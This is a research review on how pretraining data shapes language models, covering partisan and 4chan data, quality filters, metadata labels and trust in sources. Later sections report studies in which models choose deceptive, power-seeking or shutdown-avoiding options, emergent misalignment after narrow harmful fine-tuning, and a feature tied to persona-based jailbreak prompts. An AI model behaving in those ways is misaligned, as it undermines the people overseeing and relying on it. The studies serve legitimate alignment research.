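Combining registers helped. When Myntti and colleagues mixed how-to pages, descriptions and pages with both how-to and informational labels, the model scored 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb. Adding opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the highest in the study. Adding narrative as well gave 47.2%, and then adding forum discussion gave 46.4%. Every model was trained on the same total amount of text, so each added register reduced the amount from the others, and the last drop doesn't prove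 that discussion does harm.

These tests measure skill but not voice. Myntti and colleagues point out that a model trained on lyrics was bound to do poorly because none of the tests involves poetry. They didn't examine whether the news model sounds like a reporter when it gives advice, or whether the opinion model starts more arguments. Nieth and colleagues compared Biber's features in chat models and human writing, and their method could help answer the first question. It classes a model as different if its writing is further from human writing than two random samples of human texts usually are from each other.

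The results for skill fit either view of what models learn. Stories describe more social situations than recipes do, so training on stories should improve a model's answers to social questions whether or not it learns anything about who writes stories.

### One party's text

Opinions seem closer to character than skills do. In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues tried to capture the opinions of American Democrats and Republicans with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They identified committed partisans on Twitter by which politicians those users followed, collected about 4.8 million tweets from each side, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

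To compare how the Republican and Democratic models described Joe Biden, the researchers prompted each with "Joe Biden is the", sampled 1,000 continuations and averaged their sentiment using an automatic classifier. They predicted that the party whose model produced the more positive text would also like Biden more. They repeated this for each of 30 public figures and groups that 3,080 Americans had rated in an April 2020 survey. Over five runs, the predictions were right 97% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30 items. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right 70% of the time. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "liar" for the Republican model and "hero" for the Democratic model.

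But the models may have mostly repeated their training data. When Jiang and colleagues searched the tweets for each person's surname or each group's name and averaged the sentiment, they got 28 of 30 right. They also found that, with the most successful prompt, 65% of the tweets generated by the Republican model and 70% of those generated by the Democratic model appeared in the training data.

Another comparison fits better with the idea that models already contain many speakers. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3, with no partisan fine-tuning, a prompt beginning "As a Republican, I think" or "As a Democrat, I think". With one wording of the rest of the prompt, GPT-3 also got 28 right, and with three others it got 25. Pretraining had evidently linked party membership to opinions, and a few words could bring those opinions out. Still, party names and party opinions often appear on the same page,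 so a model wouldn't need to represent a partisan to make the link.

As recently as 2026, *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* proposed training such models on posts from particular states, metropolitan areas or congressional districts.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested models on more general political questions. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after removing posts that a classifier judged hateful. The questions were the 62 statements of the political compass, an online questionnaire that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. To get RoBERTa's answer, they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared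 the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest social shift came from training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved its score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Feng and colleagues also tried training on more text and with more passes through it, but the models' scores didn't become extreme. The questionnaire is a crude measure, and they note that critics have called its statements vague and its scoring unclear.

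Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions at detecting hatred of white people. On posts aimed at Black people, for example, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. The source therefore had a small effect on a task that was not part of the partisan training.

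The small differences between the versions have two possible explanations. Each version may have taken on some of a community's outlook, as a speaker account holds, or it may have learned only which words that community uses as insults and which it uses neutrally. Partisan text is poorly suited to separating these explanations because it states partisan opinions openly.

### What 4chan changes

Feng and colleagues filtered out hateful posts, so their results don't show what a model would learn from a community known for them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset, and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the proportion of 4chan text from zero to 25%. For each mixture, they trained two models from different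 random settings.

The models then continued prompts from two test sets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues also tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which here meant shifting the activity of 30 attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) away from toxicity. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

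| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity, no 4chan | Real Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the models trained on 4chan were more toxic than those trained without it. After every treatment in the table they were less toxic, though only slightly after instruction fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan proportion of about 10% and rose again beyond that. Stronger steering brought the 4chan models' ToxiGen score down to 2.6, but it also made them noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

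Li and colleagues explain this by superposition, the overlap between features that makes a change to one disturb others. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is its overlap with its closest neighbour. In a toy network with four dimensions for twelve features, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. A model that has seldom met toxic text may likewise store toxicity in a direction it also uses for other things. In the real models, simple classifiers reading single attention heads detected toxic text about one percentage point better after training with 25% 4chan. That is a small average gain, but there were also more heads with especially high accuracy, and steering relies on the best heads.

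The effect of asking the models to be respectful gives some support to the idea that they learn types of speaker. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the request barely changed the toxicity score of the model trained without 4chan data but nearly halved the score of the model trained with it. Training on many 4chan posts might lead a model to represent the posters as a distinct type of speaker and give that type less weight when the prompt calls for respect. But a well-separated toxicity feature would produce the same result even if the model represented no types of speaker. The study measured toxicity in the text and didn't test whether the models had picked up the posters' beliefs or the quality of their advice.

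Removing toxic text from training data can make a model worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes filtering the Pile, a large public training set, for toxicity. Removing about 9% of the text reduced the model's toxic writing by about 18% on a combined measure but made it about 1% worse at recognising toxicity.

### Quality filters as a choice of speakers

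Few developers train a general-purpose model on a single community, but many use a quality filter, a classifier that scores web pages so that only high-scoring ones go into the training set. This changes the speakers' shares in the mixture formula. If a filter keeps a fraction $k_s$ of the pages by speaker $s$, and pages are of similar length, that speaker's new share is

$$p'(s) = \frac{p(s)\,k_s}{\sum_t p(t)\,k_t}$$

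The same calculation works for types of page, such as the discussion pages that DCLM's filter favours and FineWeb-Edu's filter tends to remove.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing a quality filter rates highly. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which scores pages higher if they resemble books, Wikipedia or articles popular on Reddit more than random web pages. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched each school to data about its area.

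Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores, but the individual effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, scores were one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and choice of pronouns had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points.

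Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between the filter's scores for accurate and inaccurate news outlets. The filter therefore selects professional-sounding writing, whether or not it is true. Joshi and colleagues suggested that models might use formality as a sign of truthfulness. If they do, training on text selected by this filter would do little to teach them when formal writing is false.

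Newer filters also respond to writing style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, aiming to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with three filters designed to find educational pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the other two filters' averages rose by more. With a cut-off of 3, the filters accepted 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages whose originals scored 2 or less. The rewriting probably changed some of the content too, so these figures only approximate the effect of style.

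DCLM's filter comes closest to choosing a particular speaker. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced it, describes training the filter's classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, each paired with its top-voted answer.

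This choice can penalize other kinds of good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained in the same way gave many well-written, informative texts no chance of being high quality. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as poor. The preference has also spread to other training sets, since *GneissWeb* (2025) uses DCLM's classifier as one of its two classifiers of this kind.

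Wettig and colleagues tested how much of a filter's benefit comes from its choice of topics and formats by reproducing each filter's mixture of them without using the filter to pick individual pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the mixture alone produced up to 84% of the improvement in test scores. DCLM's mixture produced a considerably smaller share, so its filter must select for something finer than topic and format. That could be a patient way of explaining, accuracy, or clear sentences.

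### Text about AI systems

In all these cases the model learns from what a community writes. It can also learn what the Assistant is like from what other people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much of this writing a model was trained on and measured how it later behaved as an AI assistant.

Researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. For one model, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI. For others, they added synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the training text. For some further models, they added the documents only near the end of pretraining.

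The test had 4,174 questions about situations involving deception, power-seeking or avoiding shutdown, each with one good option and one bad one. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to them. They tested the base models and then gave all of them the same further training as chat assistants. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, which is a simpler measure than the judge-scored misalignment rate used for emergent misalignment.

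| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, covered questions | Base model, new questions | Chat model, covered questions | Chat model, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found in the web data | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
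| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Training on documents about good AI had a very large effect, and much of it survived chat training. Adding these documents worked better than removing web text about AI. General ability fell by two to four points on average across seven tests.

The effect of documents about bad AI depended on when they appeared in training. Spread through pretraining, they made the base model slightly worse on the questions they covered, but the chat model trained from it made fewer bad choices than one pretrained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan. Placed at the end of pretraining, the same kind of document made both the base and chat models considerably worse. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference, and they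 had the budget for only one training run per condition.

The persona selection model predicts the main result. Documents about AI are evidence of how the Assistant behaves, so good examples should lead the language model to predict a good Assistant. The documents describe AI systems from the outside, while in the test the model is told that it is one, so it did more than continue text in the voice it had read. Text statistics can still explain the result, because the added documents repeatedly mention AI alongside careful choices, and the test is a choice between a careful option and a reckless one. The new questions don't rule this out, because they covered similar dangers in the same two-option format.

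Tice and colleagues also tried adding kind and reliable AI characters to old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, but this less similar text improved the models' choices far less. They suggest this may be because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't apply lessons from everyday kindness to dangerous situations. The result fits poorly with the idea that a model readily forms a general idea of a good AI character from examples of one.

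Training on the documents about good AI lowered the base models' scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but chat training removed most of the differences. The documents had little effect on broader traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned them on narrow harmful data. If the documents had made a good Assistant much more probable in general, we would expect at least some resistance to that fine-tuning.

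## What happens when documents are labelled with their source

In standard training, a model has to infer each page's source from its text. In metadata conditioning, researchers put a label, such as the site's web domain, in front of every document. This lets them change the source information without changing the text, which they can't do by training on one community's posts. A user can also put a label in a prompt after training. If the model has learned to associate a careless forum's name with the people who write there, putting that name in a prompt should make the model's answers worse, even on subjects the forum never discusses.

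### Control codes

Keskar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, described an early labelled model with 1.63 billion parameters in *CTRL* (2019). They trained it with "control codes" for sources such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg (a library of old books) and Amazon reviews. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counts around 50 of these codes. A user who began a prompt with a code got text in the style of that source. With the review code, the user could also add a high or low rating to get praise or complaints.

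Some of CTRL's codes had names broader than their sources. According to *BOLD* (2021), which measured bias in generated text, the Opinion code came from one Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the Thought code from another for idle observations. Anyone who asked CTRL for an opinion therefore got text in the style of a single debating forum.

A model trained on labelled documents can also infer the source of a text. It gives the probability of the text under each code, and Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into an estimate of how likely each source is. Keskar and colleagues suggested using this link between codes and training data to study what the model had learned from each domain.

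### Labels that speed up training

Most users don't supply a label, so a model that depends on one is of limited use. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, dealt with this problem in a method they call MeCo, which works as follows:

1. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text.
2. For the first 90% of training, the model reads the domain and then the document. Training scores only its predictions of the document, so it never has to predict the label.
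3. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the model reads plain documents and gets used to working without labels.

The last step is essential. When Gao and colleagues left it out and tested the model without labels, it averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels.

With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7%. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to do as well, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. They also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on three different web datasets. However, the model trained with labels was no better at predicting plain text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.2 for the one trained without them.

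Gao and colleagues then added a made-up web address to the prompt to suit each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. This raised the labelled model's average to 57.2% but barely changed the unlabelled model's. Since factquizmaster.com isn't a real site, the labelled model can't have memorised what follows that address and must have generalised from the words in it.

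They also tried two real addresses on four tests, this time without giving the model any worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | No address | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com (a trivia site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
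| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

Scores in the 4chan column are only one to three points lower on tests of 1,000 questions each, which is not much more than chance could produce. If the drops are real, they may show the forum's carelessness carrying over to school science, a subject few people go there for. The trivia site had a larger effect, which text statistics easily explain, because one would expect short questions with correct answers after such an address.

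Gao and colleagues also tested whether naming a source changed how toxic the models' writing was. They sampled 4,096 passages from each model and scored them with an automatic classifier. Starting with Wikipedia's address made both models' writing less toxic, with a larger drop for the model trained on labelled documents. The model trained without labels presumably responded because ordinary web pages also mention Wikipedia's address.

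### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) couldn't reproduce MeCo's result with a similar model, which they suggest may be due to differences in training data and test software. They did get a benefit when they labelled pages with their full web addresses and mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training. Their model then needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion without labels. The benefit appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples; without them, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the unlabelled one 46.7%.

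In that study, labels for quality, topic and format didn't help. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) later found that such labels do help if they are detailed enough. A quality score with one decimal place improved the model, but the same score rounded to a whole number (3, 4 or 5) did not. The table shows results from Gao and colleagues and from *Beyond URLs*. The two columns use different tests and training data, so scores are comparable only within a column.

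| Label in front of each document | Average score, MeCo | Average score, *Beyond URLs* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 46.7% |
| Full page address | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| Web domain | 56.7% | 47.2% |
| Only the ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2% | |
| Only the part of the address after the domain | | 46.9% |
| Random string standing for each domain | 56.7% | |
| Short description written by a language model | 56.6% | 47.3% |
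| One of 576 combinations of topic and format | | 46.7% |
| Quality score, rounded | | 46.6% |
| Quality score, detailed | | 47.3% |
| The same five new tokens every time | | 47.1% |

Gao and colleagues ran each version once, so differences of a few tenths of a point in their column could be due to chance. *Beyond URLs* gives averages over three runs for every version that beat the unlabelled model.

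The most informative result is that a meaningless random string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" helped as much as the real domain. The labels evidently help by showing which pages belong together, even if the model has no prior information about the site. Meaning still matters for making up useful new addresses, which nobody could do for a model trained on random strings.

A model would need such grouping to learn about a community's writers from many separate pages. But in Gao and colleagues' tests, labelling a page with a description of its content, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well as labelling it with its source. So the faster learning isn't good evidence that the model is learning about speakers. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn faster because it learns to give more weight to useful groups of pages, or because it organises what it reads better.

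The last row of the table is also a reason for caution. Those five tokens were identical in front of every document, so they gave the model no information, yet they produced two-fifths of the gain from full addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to the tokens varied with the document's quality. They think the model had learned by itself to use the tokens to track quality.

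*Beyond URLs* trained small classifiers to identify which of 13 authors had written an article in the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, from a model's internal activity after at most 100 tokens. The classifiers did better with models trained on page addresses or detailed topic descriptions than with the unlabelled model. Training on addresses therefore made differences between writers easier to detect in the model's activity, although none of these labels was designed to identify an author. However, newspaper writers tend to have their own subjects, so the classifiers could have relied partly on topic.

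### Turning a label up

Labels for topic and format didn't speed up training in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, but they worked well for controlling what a model writes. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran the model twice at each step, once with the label and once without. If $\ell$ stands for the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, they then chose the next token using

$$\ell_{\text{guided}} = \ell_{\text{no label}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{label}} - \ell_{\text{no label}})$$

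With $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and with $\gamma = 1$ the model writes as it normally would after the label. Larger values exaggerate the label's effect. When given the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated, the model gave a sensible reason at $\gamma = 1$ and then moved on to Roman clothing. It blamed "his taste in makeup" at $\gamma = 2$ and his jewellery at $\gamma = 4$.

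On 50 health prompts, a label for health articles with $\gamma = 1.5$ raised the average quality score of a model trained with labels from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10, with GPT-4o as the judge. The same label and $\gamma$ didn't improve a model trained without labels. But on history prompts with a label for high quality, the model trained without labels scored higher than the one trained with them, so training with labels doesn't always make a model easier to guide.

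The researchers also had the model complete "Paris is known for" under the addresses of different sites. Under Reddit's address, it wrote chattily about nightlife and a community of amateur actors. Under a medical news site's address, it wrote praise for the city's doctors and credited Paris with the discovery of insulin, which happened in Toronto. This suggests that a model can learn a source's subject and tone without learning what makes it reliable. The evidence is a single sample from a small model, though, which may not have learned where insulin was discovered.

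### Less practice at guessing the source

Labels can also make a model worse at working out the source on its own. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages, where they knew exactly how every sequence was generated.

Their grammar builds a sequence in five stages. It starts with one symbol, and at each stage it replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. Each stage has two alternative sets of rules, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars, and the researchers picked one at random for each sequence. A full label gives the choices at all five stages, while a partial label gives only the choices at the first stage or the first three. They trained models with each amount of labelling, always leaving half the sequences unlabelled. They then gave each model the beginning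 of a new sequence without a label and checked whether its continuation was grammatical.

| Stages labelled in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. With 25 tokens or more they recovered, and those trained with partial labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels, but full labels never brought a clear benefit.

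Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the mixture formula in which the label takes the place of the speaker. Training on labelled sequences teaches the model to continue a text from a known source, but not to infer the source from the text, because the label already gives it. This matters less with a long prompt, which makes the source easy to infer.

They checked this by training classifiers to read the label from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five stages labelled, but they beat chance on the unlabelled model. By 50 to 100 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

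But this explanation is incomplete. Higuchi and colleagues counted a continuation as correct if it followed the combined rules of all the grammars, so a model could guess the wrong grammar and still be marked correct. The labelled models also predicted the next token as well as the unlabelled one, even near the start of a sequence. If they were much worse at guessing the grammar, their predictions there should have been worse too.

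Still, the pattern fits Fan and colleagues' finding that page addresses helped only when the prompt contained worked examples. It also suggests that a model becomes good at inferring who is speaking partly because its training documents aren't labelled with their source. The *Guardian* result doesn't contradict this, since its classifiers could use up to 100 tokens of each article.

### Learning which source to believe

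A model might learn how reliable a source is from how well its claims agree with other documents. Gao and colleagues describe an early experiment on a related question, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text. Putting a special token in front of each biography helped the models memorise more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped models recognise a valuable source, and that domain names in front of web pages would do the same. However, their models only had to tell apart two kinds of text, neither of which was false.

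Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, added false statements. They fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with made-up aliases. The training had two stages:

1. The model read short definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". It also read separate questions and answers about each alias. Under one tag, the definitions always agreed with the answers, so that xyz really was a queen. Under the other tag, they never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from this agreement or disagreement.
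2. The model then read definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions or answers about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently.

When the researchers later asked questions about the new aliases, the model gave more correct answers about those defined under the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the person's name. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it had learned both but made less use of the definitions under the other tag when answering.

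The effect depended on how reliable the tags were. When half the definitions under each tag were true, the tags made no difference. When 95% were true under one tag and 5% under the other, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag. It had learned to rely on a statement according to its source, even when other training documents contradicted the statement.

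In one result that doesn't fit this pattern, the model answered the direct question about names better for a third tag, which it had never seen before, than for the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why, and the model did better for the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. With separate stages, the evidence that the model discounted the unreliable source is stronger than the evidence that it trusted the reliable one.

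They found a partial explanation in how training changes the model's weights. Let $g_{\text{def}}$ be the gradient of the model's error on a definition and $g_{\text{q}}$ the gradient of its error on a question about the same alias. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the error on the question by about

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{def}} \cdot g_{\text{q}}$$

so a definition helps more when the two gradients point in similar directions. After the first stage, the gradients were more similar for new definitions under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one, before the model had trained on any of them. The first stage had therefore changed how the model would learn from later text. The researchers aren't sure what causes the gradients to line up.

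Simple word association does not easily explain this result, because the model had never seen the new aliases or the new people with either tag. It had learned something general about each source and applied it to new cases, as it would have to if models infer an author. But the sources had no other traits, and the new statements had the same form as the old ones. The result could also mean that the model had learned to read two random strings as roughly "is" and "is not", a possibility that Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss.

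Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, made up 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets, and the researchers varied how often that outlet was TechNews. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on this data, then asked it what the other 20 chatbots do.

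| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When a source was right three-quarters of the time, the model chose its answer in more than nine cases out of ten. This is sensible, since always choosing the better source gives the most correct answers. But TechNews was the better source in every uneven test, and the model may have already favoured it because a technology outlet sounds like a better authority on chatbots. The 60% in the last row would fit that explanation. Swapping the two sources' names would have shown whether it was right.

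Berglund and colleagues asked the model only to recall what a chatbot does. Their early attempts to have it behave as the more reliable source described were inconclusive. So the model had learned which source to repeat, but it isn't clear that it would act on what that source said.

Both experiments used explicit tags, which most web pages lack. But a classifier can recover much about a page's source from clues in the page, so a model might learn to trust or distrust a style of writing as it would a tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave it to future work to reproduce their effect with the data that real language models train on.

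### Trust in a source the model is reading

A model that searches the web has to judge sources in its prompt, which is a different task from learning about them in training. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured how well chat models do this. They had GPT-4o write pages about made-up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, along with conspiratorial rants of unknown origin. They gave each page a matching web address and told the chat models in the prompt to ignore untrustworthy sources.

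In one task, only an unreliable page contained the answer, so the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In another, a reliable and an unreliable page disagreed about a number. In a third, the model wrote a summary from a reliable and an unreliable page, and failed if it included a fact found only in the unreliable one. The table shows how often four models failed.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
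|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4chan has the answer | 91% | 100% | 37% | 99% |
| Britannica and 4chan disagree | 18% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Britannica and Reddit disagree | 41% | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| Summary from Britannica and 4chan | 46% | 20% | 7% | 41% |

When two sources disagreed, the models usually followed the better one, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason at length before answering. When there was nothing to compare the bad source with, most of them repeated it, even though all the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but still included a grant programme from the fan fiction in its summary.

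These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The first task also partly tests obedience, because a model could reasonably report what a page says if it assumes the user wants that. Because the pages had both an address and a matching style, the results don't show which of the two the models relied on. The models made more mistakes on real news articles, where reliable and unreliable pages look more alike. GPT-4o, for example, failed on 29% of real pairs and 20% of synthetic ones.

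Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining is partly to blame, because models have to tell unlabelled sources apart mainly by style. They suggest that training with labels might help. The experiments with tags give some support, but they measured what a model remembers from training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put definitions into the prompt instead, the model used them, but the tags did not have the effect they had on learning. A model that learned in training to discount a source may still copy from it when a page from that source is in the prompt.

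In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), Guan tested whether models trust a source in general or only on certain subjects. The six chat models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about a year old by then. In the first study, each model rated the credibility of vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan tested each model both as itself and in the role of a real survey participant, which made twelve cases. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from the scientist, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, but in ten of the twelve cases the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements with words like "entropy" and "decoherence", leaving them just as empty, the models found them more credible from the scientist in ten of the twelve cases.

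The models therefore seem to rely more on who usually talks this way than on who is more likely to be right. This is roughly what text statistics would predict, since spiritual vocabulary and spiritual leaders often appear together on the web. Guan offers this explanation and a second one, that developers train assistants to treat religious beliefs with respect. Comparing base models with their chat versions would help separate the two. The study used only two statements of each kind, so the effect may not hold for other wordings.

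Another of Guan's studies gave the models evidence about two invented villagers who forecast the level of a river for twenty weeks. The evidence was the men's full record, in which one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated claims from 0 to 100 when one man or the other supported them. The table shows how many more points a claim received when the better forecaster supported it.

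| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes of village events | Spirits as the cause of the same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more on a new subject, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever. This is better evidence of reasoning about a speaker than the ratings of New Age statements, because neither man had a reputation or style that the models could have learned in training. When the better forecaster said that a river spirit had told him the answers, all six models gave his support less weight on questions about natural causes, although his record was the same. The models were responding to how he claimed to know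 things as well as to how often he had been right.

The numbers for spirits may be small because the models rated spirits too unlikely for anyone's support to matter. Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a lifelong villager in a world where people take spirits to exist. The models then started with much higher ratings for spiritual claims. Four of the five still gave the better forecaster more credit on natural causes than on spiritual ones, while Qwen gave him about equal credit on both. In this setting, Sonnet treated his record as evidence about spirits only when he said that his forecasts came from a spirit, and it then gave him clearly more credit on spiritual claims.

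## Whether models hold a speaker's character apart from style

If a model keeps a speaker's character apart from their style, its internal activity should contain a direction for a trait such as recklessness that stays much the same in a textbook and in a forum thread. Strengthening that direction should make the model's advice worse without necessarily changing its tone. Researchers have found many directions that change a model's conduct, but most come from comparing texts that differ in both character and style. Villains and pirates, for example, also have distinctive ways of speaking. Judging whether a direction represents character alone therefore requires knowing how the study obtained it as well as what effect it has.

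### Features that bad training strengthens

Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" feature, wanted to know what changes inside GPT-4o when training on narrow bad data makes it malicious. OpenAI later used much the same method to find the assistant features, but Wang and colleagues looked for features whose activity had risen. They trained their sparse autoencoder on the model's activity as it read pretraining text, then compared GPT-4o with nine misaligned versions on 44 test questions. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment in GPT-4o while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They then read the passages on which those ten were most active.

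The most powerful feature responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona. Strengthening it makes ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the test questions revealed any misalignment.

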